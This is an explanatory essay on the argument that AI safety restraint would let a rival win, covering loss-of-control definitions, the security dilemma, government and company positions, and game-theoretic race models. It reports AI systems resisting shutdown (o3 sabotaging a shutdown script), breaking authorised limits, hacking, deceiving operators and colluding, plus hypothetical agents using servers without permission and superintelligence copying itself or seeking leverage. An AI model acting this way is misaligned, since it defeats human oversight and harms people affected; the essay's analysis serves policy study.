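# The "race to win" argument against AI safety restraint, and how national security communities weigh the risk of losing control of AI

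## What the race argument says and what loss of control means

The race argument is the claim that a country or company must not slow its AI development for safety's sake, because a rival would then win. Officials, executives and commentators use it against both modest and sweeping proposals, and in the United States the rival they mean is nearly always China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives some American examples. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. President Donald Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

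Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, traces the idea that machines might surpass humans and keep improving to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even cleverer machines. He called the first machine to surpass people "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

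Restraint means any deliberate limit on the speed or kind of AI development for the sake of safety. A mild form is a rule that companies must test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) mentions two stronger ones. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories of an October 2025 statement wanted a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. An argument that works against this prohibition may not work against a testing requirement.

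### The argument in four premises

Without the slogans, the race argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI will bring decisive power to whoever has it first.
2. A rival is close and will not stop.
3. Restraint costs speed.
4. A rival's victory would be worse than the added risk that comes with haste.

Therefore, do not slow down.

Premise 1 depends on the notion of a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to dominate its rivals. The usual mechanism is Good's, in which a lead of months could grow much larger once AI systems do AI research. Some analysts fear that the leader could then cancel an adversary's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite for the opposing view, thinks that countermeasures would thwart even a superintelligence's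 attempts to do this. The premise is also awkward for the people who rely on it, because if AI is powerful enough to give one state control of the world, an AI system that nobody controls may be powerful enough to take it. A stronger case for premise 1 therefore also raises the potential losses under premise 4.

Premise 2 combines a claim about how close a rival is with a prediction about how it will behave. The prediction could be wrong even if the claim is right, since a close rival might still be willing to stop if the other side stopped. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Premise 3 is plainly true of a long pause but much less obviously true of a short round of tests, particularly if the tests catch faults that would have caused delays later.

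The argument depends most on premise 4, which people seldom state explicitly. The Pentagon did so in its January 2026 AI strategy, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." (Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.) In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang linked this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They feared that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

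Taken literally, though, premise 4 compares an event with a risk. A decision-maker needs to know how much restraint changes the odds of each bad outcome. Suppose restraint raises the chance of a rival's victory by *q*, and haste raises the chance of losing control by *r*. Let *V* be the cost of the rival's victory and *C* the cost of lost control. Then, leaving other costs and benefits aside, refusing to slow down is the better choice only if

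*q* × *V* > *r* × *C*.

In an invented example, a testing rule raises the rival's chance of winning by five percentage points, and skipping it raises the chance of losing control by two. Skipping the rule is then the better choice if the rival's victory would be more than two-fifths as bad as losing control. If the two figures are swapped, the rival's victory would have to be more than two and a half times as bad, which is hard to argue if losing control could include human extinction. Someone can therefore think a rival's victory would be terrible and still favour a safety rule.

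The inequality overstates the case for restraint in one respect, as advocates of speed can fairly point out. A careless rival can lose control of its own system, and the damage could spread beyond its borders. If the rival will race regardless, one country's caution removes only part of the danger, so *r* is smaller than it first appears.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a subtler version of the argument in June 2024. He said the United States should race now to build a lead, then "cash in" part of it to get safety right. This plan works only if the lead is long enough to give some of it up and the government wants to use that time for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration wants to do so.

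### What it means to lose control of an AI system

Loss of control is a state in which an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and people can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. Both conditions must hold, so a system that breaks a rule but stops when someone tells it to has not escaped control. This definition closely follows the one Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give in their February paper. Other bodies draw the boundary elsewhere, and some distinguish degrees of loss of control.

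In a small hypothetical case of loss of control, a shop uses an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices by email, and the agent begins to threaten customers who owe nothing. The owner presses stop, but the agent has already set up a scheduled job on a server it had no permission to use, and the emails keep going out all weekend. The shop has lost control of its agent for those two days. It can't take back the emails, which anger some customers and might lead to a lawyer's letter.

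At the other extreme is a superintelligence that pursues some aim nobody intended, with human extinction as the worst possible result. Rendall and colleagues describe how it might resist by spreading copies of itself through the internet, hacking into critical systems for bargaining leverage, or persuading people to leave it running. It could also harm people without hating them, by using up resources they need. Stephen Hawking compared this to people flooding an anthill when they build a hydroelectric dam.

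Misalignment links the invoices to the extinction. It is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, and it can arise in ordinary ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than collect the coin, and its performance in training did not reveal the difference. In another experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that they were right without making them right more often.

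Severe loss of control requires more than misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out three conditions: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access to do so. Some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

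In February the report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, and that agents still consistently failed at longer tasks. Part of that assessment was soon out of date. In July and August 2026 several frontier models broke through the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their September survey report that these incidents showed AI could carry out a hack from start to finish, deceive human operators and collude in secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute each published an account of an incident. People could still investigate and make corrections, so the incidents met only the first half of the definition.

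People may also lose control more slowly, by handing over one decision after another until they no longer exercise real oversight, without any system having broken a rule. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this loss of control *to* AI and distinguish it from loss of control *of* AI. The definition above fits loss of control *of* AI much better, and most of the argument about racing concerns that kind.

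### Misuse, malfunction and lost control

Officials often group three different dangers under one heading. A single example, an electricity grid that relies on an AI system to balance supply and demand, can show how they differ.

If a hostile government uses AI to break into the grid and black out a city, that is misuse, because the AI is doing what its user intends. If the grid's own AI misreads a sensor and shuts down a substation, and an engineer overrides it and restores the power, that is an ordinary malfunction. If the grid's AI reroutes power against instructions, disables the monitoring that would reveal it, and keeps going while engineers try and fail to stop it, the engineers have lost control.

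Loss of control can overlap with misuse and malfunction. Someone could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape oversight, which would start as misuse and end as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that a malfunction without any misalignment could also cause loss of control if the system had enough access and power. The practical test is whether people can still stop the system and repair what it did, whatever the cause.

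Official uses of "loss of control" are broad, which makes the term harder to define. Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed documents from several safety-critical industries and found that American defence texts use it for adversaries seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon, for lost or stolen information, and for mishaps in air combat. The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines a loss-of-control scenario to include an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which, read literally, covers a good deal of ordinary buggy software.

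The confusion matters because these dangers call for different policies. An adversary's misuse of AI looks like a reason to stay ahead of that adversary. But a country can also lose control of a system its own companies built in a hurry, and that risk is a reason not to rush. An official who hears "loss of control" and thinks of an enemy capturing a weapon will wrongly count the risk in favor of racing when weighing premise 4.

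### The security dilemma

The race argument treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Scholars of international relations have long had reasons to doubt this, and the best-known statement of those reasons comes from the American political scientist Robert Jervis. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a householder within a country can put bars on the windows, alarming only burglars. Such harmless precautions are rare between states, which have no authority above them to enforce promises. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened every state with a coast, a colony or overseas trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them.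 Jervis thought they were right but overlooked what their own fleet could do to Germany.

Two of Jervis's historical cases closely resemble the present dispute. One is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, which insiders called "the super". Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered with the equivalent of premise 4: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

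The other case is a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, only Russia did, or both did. On that comparison, Britain should build. Jervis noticed that the memorandum never mentioned the fourth possibility, that neither side builds, and said the omission strongly biased the analysis. The race argument likewise covers winning and losing but leaves out mutual restraint, usually because premise 2 rules it out as impossible.

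The security dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to make that distinction difficult. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles. Similar computing equipment can also serve either a hospital or an army. Because AI has such a wide range of uses, most scholars avoid calling the competition as a whole an "arms race". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that many of them use the term "technology race" instead.

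None of this proves that restraint is wise. Jervis himself gave the counterexample of British leaders in the 1930s, who misread Hitler because they were too wary of provoking a Germany they saw as merely insecure. A frightened state and an aggressive one can look alike from outside, and mistaking either for the other is dangerous.

AI also adds a danger that the naval race lacked, since battleships stayed under their admirals' command. Rendall and colleagues count two familiar risks in an AI race, that the rival wins and that the contest leads to war, and a third, that both sides lose because neither controls what it has built.

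### Whose judgement matters

A country's national security community consists of the current and former officials, military officers, intelligence analysts and outside specialists whose daily work is to judge rivals, assess threats and advise governments on them. In the United States, they work in the Defense Department, the State Department, the White House, the intelligence agencies and Congress, as well as in universities and research institutes. Other countries have similar but smaller communities.

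National security experts have no special authority on whether a future AI system will be misaligned. Computer scientists know more about that, and they disagree with one another. But premises 2 and 4 depend on how close the rival is, what it intends and what its victory would mean. National security experts study those questions for a living, and an AI executive who cites China in response to a proposed safety rule is relying on their authority. The experts' beliefs matter even when they are mistaken. Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that many conflicts grow out of how leaders perceive one another rather than out of real clashes of interest. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues extend this idea to AI, arguing that governments will act on what their advisers believe the technology can do. Those beliefs may rest on little evidence. The Institute for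 Security and Technology ran two crisis simulations that included a loss-of-control incident and found a real gap in knowledge about what the consequences would be.

Two questions remain. Do the four premises hold, separately and together? And do security analysts and governments count losing control of AI as a harm to the national interest, or do they count only losing the race?

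## How governments and AI companies argue for speed

President Trump and Leopold Aschenbrenner both want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Trump says that machines will not take over the world, while Aschenbrenner thinks people could lose control of them and sees that as a reason for America to lead. An objection that refutes one of these arguments may not apply to the other, so each needs to be assessed separately.

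### Dominance

The simplest argument is that the United States must lead in AI because decisive power goes to whoever has advanced AI first (premise 1). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argued this way in 2024. Its annual report recommended to Congress a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

In January 2025, soon after returning to office, Trump turned the idea into policy. He revoked a Biden administration directive on AI oversight and ordered his agencies to plan for continued American dominance. The resulting plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, came out that July. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. The plan joins premise 3 to premise 1, on the logic that if rules slow development, repealing them will speed it up.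 In June 2026 Trump signed another order that let companies choose whether to have the government review their new models.

The strongest case for dominance is that falling behind is harder to reverse than moving too fast. A government that leads can correct its mistakes later by writing rules or ordering a company to withdraw a model, while a government that falls behind may never catch up, because the leader's AI systems will by then be improving themselves. This reasoning supports moving fast and fixing problems along the way when the problems are faulty products. It does not hold for loss of control, which worries advocates of restraint most and which people by definition can no longer reverse. Supporters of speed can defend the argument only by showing that loss of control is very unlikely.

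Trump goes further and says that loss of control will not happen. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on frontier developers to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. The next day, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and said, "frankly, I want to keep it that way". According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". A day later he telephoned a conference in Los Angeles where Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, was speaking. He called the warnings a hoax and said, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world."

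In terms of the inequality in the previous section, Trump sets *r* to zero. If haste adds nothing to the chance of losing control, any benefit from speed justifies it, and there is no need to ask how bad a Chinese victory would be. The argument is simple but fragile, because it depends entirely on a prediction about technology for which Trump offered no evidence. He did argue that existing law was enough, writing in a social media post that The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reproduces that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. This answers people who fear reckless companies, since the threat of prosecution works on executives, but it doesn't help with an AI system that has stopped obeying the company.

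His other remarks that weekend were less absolute. He accepted that there might be some regulation, without saying what kind, and suggested that winning the competition would itself help with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, asked for "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away". He also said that losing the American edge over China would be a national security threat. These are the two dangers in premise 4, and Johnson did not say what should happen when reducing one increases the other.

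The administration has also stopped models when it saw a danger it recognised. In June 2026 it barred Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that people could get around the safeguards against hacking. Garekar notes that they had to use export control law because Congress had passed no AI safety law. The ban slowed an American frontier developer, so the administration's objection to restraint is narrower than Trump's slogan suggests. It will delay a company to prevent people from misusing a model, but it has dismissed the idea of slowing down over what a model might do by itself.

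### Lead first, then safety

Aschenbrenner's argument of June 2024 is stronger than Trump's because it still holds if the danger turns out to be real. It concerns the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people could. A developer with a year's lead over its rivals has time to stop and check what it has made, while one with a three-week lead does not. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," Aschenbrenner wrote, and he proposed using part of it for extra alignment work during the explosion. Washington could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. The argument relies on premise 2, that China will not hold back on its own, and premise 4, that a Chinese victory could mean permanent totalitarian rule. Rendall and colleagues call the fear of such rule reasonable, given how superintelligence could aid coercion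 and manipulation.

Rendall and colleagues object mostly to the steps between gaining the lead and using it to pause for safety work. The plan requires China not to intervene while the United States pulls ahead. They see several reasons why it might not: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy an AI programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think a government might risk even nuclear war if it could see that its rival's AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to pause during that explosion. A larger lead would allow a longer pause, which would also prolong the most dangerous part of the plan.

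If no war came, Washington would still have to use its lead to secure a settlement, either by intimidating Beijing into accepting American safety rules or by disarming and overthrowing the Chinese government without unbearable losses. Rendall and colleagues think that could be very hard. They also point out that a monopoly on superintelligence would tempt American leaders to abuse their power at home. Anyone who fears that AI will make tyranny permanent therefore has to consider American tyrants as well as Chinese ones.

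An all-out race also uses up the time the plan is supposed to create, because the dangerous systems arrive sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that they would arrive in five years at an unhurried pace, with America six months ahead, or in three years if there is a race, with America a year ahead. If America spends its whole lead on safety in both cases, it gets five and a half years of alignment work without the race but only four with it, even though racing doubles its lead. Rendall and colleagues add that competition diverts people and money from safety research, makes developers more secretive and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

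A defender of Aschenbrenner could reply to the arithmetic that a month of work on the dangerous system itself, with very capable AI assistants, might teach researchers more than a year of theorising beforehand. If so, it makes sense to save safety time for the end. This reply is plausible, but it makes the objection about war more serious, and it assumes that the assistants are trustworthy.

Aschenbrenner's argument also assumes that somebody will agree to give up some of the lead to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would. They note that the government's cost-cutting drive in early 2025 targeted all probationary federal employees, which meant dismissing most of those who worked on AI. Something close to a test of this came in September 2026, when the heads of the leading American companies asked for a slowdown at a time when the president believed that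 the United States was ahead. Aschenbrenner's reasoning implies that a lead makes it possible to grant such a request, but Trump gave the lead as his reason for refusing.

### Rivals will cheat

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case against negotiated limits. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They wrote the paper in July, two months before the public argument over a slowdown, and they rely almost entirely on premise 2.

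Following the strategist Colin Gray, Dodge and Hochberg argue that states compete over technology because their political goals differ, and that the United States and China want incompatible world orders. An agreement about AI would not resolve that conflict. They don't think the Trump administration takes the conflict seriously enough. Vice President J.D. Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. Dodge and Hochberg find the administration's AI Action Plan similarly preoccupied with economics, and they count only two mentions of China in it.

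Dodge and Hochberg's main argument is that the United States and China could sign the same treaty and only the United States would slow down. They say American courts and agencies would enforce the treaty on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party stands above the law and can prevent enforcement. They cite China's conduct under trade agreements, German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. They add that China would gain from ignoring a pause that its rivals observed, because it is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware that runs them.

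Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors could not prevent this, because AI is unlike a missile. One model can do a lawyer's paperwork, write phishing emails and help design proteins on the same day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". Computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity are what matter, and they think none of these is easy to inspect or cap.

They also think that cooperation can spread the technology it is meant to contain. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, proposed in 1953, shared nuclear materials and training for civilian use, and some of both ended up in weapons programmes. They see China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to obtain Western technology while slowing down the leading country. They argue that treaties can also handicap countries that comply by limiting what they learn about the restricted weapons, while a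 country that cheats keeps experimenting.

Dodge and Hochberg instead favour a strategy of denial against China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The United States and its allies control most of the machines that print advanced chips, the chip designs and much of the skilled labour, and the strategy would use these as chokepoints. Dodge and Hochberg believe good policy could preserve the advantage for up to ten years, but they admit that current enforcement has gaps. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

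The point about unequal obedience is serious, and any treaty proposal has to answer it. Other parts of the case are hard to reconcile. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that Germany's breaches of Versailles were no secret. The other powers lacked the will to act on them. That is a good reason to worry about enforcement, but poor evidence that treaties fail because nobody can see the cheating. Their own remedy also requires tracking computing power, including rented cloud access and "the chips already in the wild". They could reply that watching allied factories is easier than inspecting Chinese data centres, which is true. But a government able to police all of that would have solved a fair part of the verification problem they call almost impossible.

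The ten years matter even more, because if chokepoints can hold China back for anything like that long, the United States has time for a few months of testing. Dodge and Hochberg conclude instead that "going as quickly as possible" is the only plausible way to keep the American advantage. Even if they are right about every treaty, a purely American safety rule would not depend on a promise that Beijing could break, and would have to be judged on how much it slowed the United States down.

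Dodge and Hochberg illustrate loss of control with a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tried to shut down several frontier models in the middle of a task. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that the scenarios were contrived, but they write that these systems are developing "a mind of their own" and conclude that controlling the *spread* of such technology is incredibly important. They don't discuss whether the country that builds it fastest can control it at home, and they no longer mention the danger when they recommend maximum speed. (A note discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this passage, working from a conversation with one of them.) In effect,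 they accept a risk of losing control in exchange for speed, without estimating how large that risk is. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon at least compared the two openly.

A later version of the article, in the institute's journal, criticises the June order against Anthropic's models. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the Commerce Department was asking for the impossible, since people can trick any cutting-edge language model into misbehaving. That may be true, but it offers little reassurance about going faster.

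### The commercial case

Technology companies have used the China argument for years, usually against particular bills. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece from before Trump's return to office, collects examples. It says Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group that campaigned against technology regulation. The group's advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The journalist Shakeel Hashim said that experienced lobbyists talk about China so much because "it works". The investor Marc Andreessen recalled that policymakers who favoured regulation changed their position when he brought up China. Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, said that his party would not support meaningful AI regulation, for the sake of American technological dominance.

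Some of this reasoning began in government. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that delay in adopting AI would "push all of the risk onto the next generation of Americans". This warning treated delay as the only risk. Four years later Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned about the dangers of such thinking. His later position shows that people can want American leadership in AI and still think a race is dangerous.

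Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a broader case in an essay of 10 August 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote his call for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The call to slow rivals deserves more attention than it gets, because a country can also widen its lead that way. Export controls on chips can slow rivals without requiring any American developer to skip a safety test, so they ought to be the first choice of anyone who wants to win and also worries about safety.

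Export controls are less attractive to a company that sells chips. The US government has repeatedly loosened its controls, and it now lets Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as though it were in a race. Chip sales also offer a rough test of whether companies make the race argument sincerely. Anyone who opposes safety rules because China might catch up should oppose selling it advanced chips at least as strongly.

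The race argument may be true even if the people making it profit from it. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI lobby to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats, and that had privileged information and a narrow interest in confrontation. This is a reason to check what companies say about China against independent evidence. Advocates of restraint face similar suspicion about their motives. David Sacks, the investor who shaped much of Trump's AI policy, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written that established companies can meet but newcomers cannot. He added that a company whose products enabled a very damaging cyberattack would face enormous liability, and so had selfish reasons to want a slowdown.

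### Competition inside company safety policies

In their safety frameworks, frontier developers make a version of the race argument in which the rival is any competitor, Chinese or American. These frameworks are voluntary documents that list the dangerous abilities the developers test for and the safeguards they will require.

OpenAI adopted its clause on 15 April 2025, with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). When it announced the change, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It justified this as a response to shifts in the frontier landscape and attached four conditions. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still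 keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. The clause was still available in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The conditions about confirmation and disclosure stop OpenAI from quietly relaxing its standards because of a rumour. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI could meet it most easily when the world was already in the most danger. Once a careless rival has released a dangerous system, the overall risk is already high, and a second such system may add little to it.

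Anthropic made a larger change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company's earlier policy promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise that promise. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the promise with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which also introduced commitments that depend on what competitors do. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told *Time* magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

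Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, describes a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. According to the policy, if one developer stopped to add safeguards while the others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

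Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For AI systems that could automate AI research, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody has trained the models, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own, but will try to follow them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

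An appendix sets out what Anthropic would do if it had, or was about to have, a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and there was clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it. The company would require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed to get one, until it no longer believed it had "a significant lead". This makes Aschenbrenner's plan company policy. It has the same weakness as the original, because the obligation to be careful lapses when a rival gets close, whether or not the model has become any safer. However, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and the July version says it would strongly consider doing so in other cases.

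Anthropic also set rules for what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own systems add relatively little to a danger that other companies' systems create anyway. If it relies on this argument when the risk across the industry is high, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain how that comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report its efforts to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. These rules make the race argument harder to use carelessly, and there are no comparable rules for the political versions of the argument.

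Whether the argument is sound depends on how much more dangerous other developers would become if one paused. Suppose four developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 7.8%. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 5.9%, which removes nearly all the risk that company was adding. For the pause to do net harm, the other three would each have to become about a third more dangerous, with a risk of roughly 2.7%. That could happen if the company that stopped had been doing safety research that the others relied on, or setting a standard that they felt pressure to match.

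A pause is more likely to increase the overall risk if the company that stops is more careful than the others. If that company poses a 1% risk and each of the others poses 2%, the others need to become only about a sixth more dangerous for the pause to do more harm than good. The case for carrying on is therefore stronger for a careful developer than for a careless one, but every developer is likely to think it is the careful one.

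Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that acknowledges the risk of losing control of AI and uses it as a reason to stay at the frontier. Its policy amounts to accepting some of that risk in order to stay there, and it admits this more openly than most. According to Semafor, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his Google DeepMind counterpart, Demis Hassabis, both suggested that no single AI company could slow down without some involvement from regulators.

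Sacks rejected this in September, writing that companies frightened by their unreleased models should slow down by themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". His advice is hard to reconcile with the race argument. If a slower American industry would hand the lead to China, it would do so whether Congress or the companies themselves had slowed it. Amodei wanted common standards among democracies and negotiations with China. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that within days Trump had called the proposal a conspiracy that would benefit China, and Chinese state media had called it an American strategy to contain China.

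## The race modelled as a game between two states

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Analysts can use it to test premise 2, that a rival will not stop, by trying to work out what the rival would do, given what it wants and what it expects its opponent to do. Two games matter most for AI.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race. Both sides therefore want to break a promise to hold back, so the promise does little unless somebody can punish a breach. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, but races if it expects the other to race. Neither side wants to break a promise to hold back, but each has to be convinced that the other will keep it.

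Two AI executives have described their position in terms that fit a trust dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, saying "I would prefer that", but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

### How rivalry wears down safety

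Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

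A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A rival's success is therefore as good as the team's own when *e* is 0, and as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. A high *μ* means that skill matters a lot and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

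*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears, but five teams still face a 60% risk.

Information about capabilities usually increases the risk. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, there is no risk if no team knows any team's capability. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take more risks, and to 42% if every team's capability is public. With public knowledge, the leading team's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, so a longer lead is safer, much as Leopold Aschenbrenner hoped. But with *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge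 (42% against 56%). Extra teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, since a weak team is then unlikely to win.

The model shows how competition erodes safety, but it assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so it can't show whether the competitors could avoid competing. The British railway memorandum of 1903 left that question out too. The model also caps enmity at 1, which excludes anyone who would rather see a disaster than a rival win.

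### When racing pays whatever the rival does

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries. Each chooses once, at the same time as the other, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. In the model, exactly one of them will develop AGI.

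The country that develops the technology first receives *A*. The other receives a smaller benefit *B*, since it can still adopt the technology. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. When either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers misuse and conflict between great powers as well as loss of control.

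Suppose the rival stays at baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − *x* and incurs the cost *c*, so it gains if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

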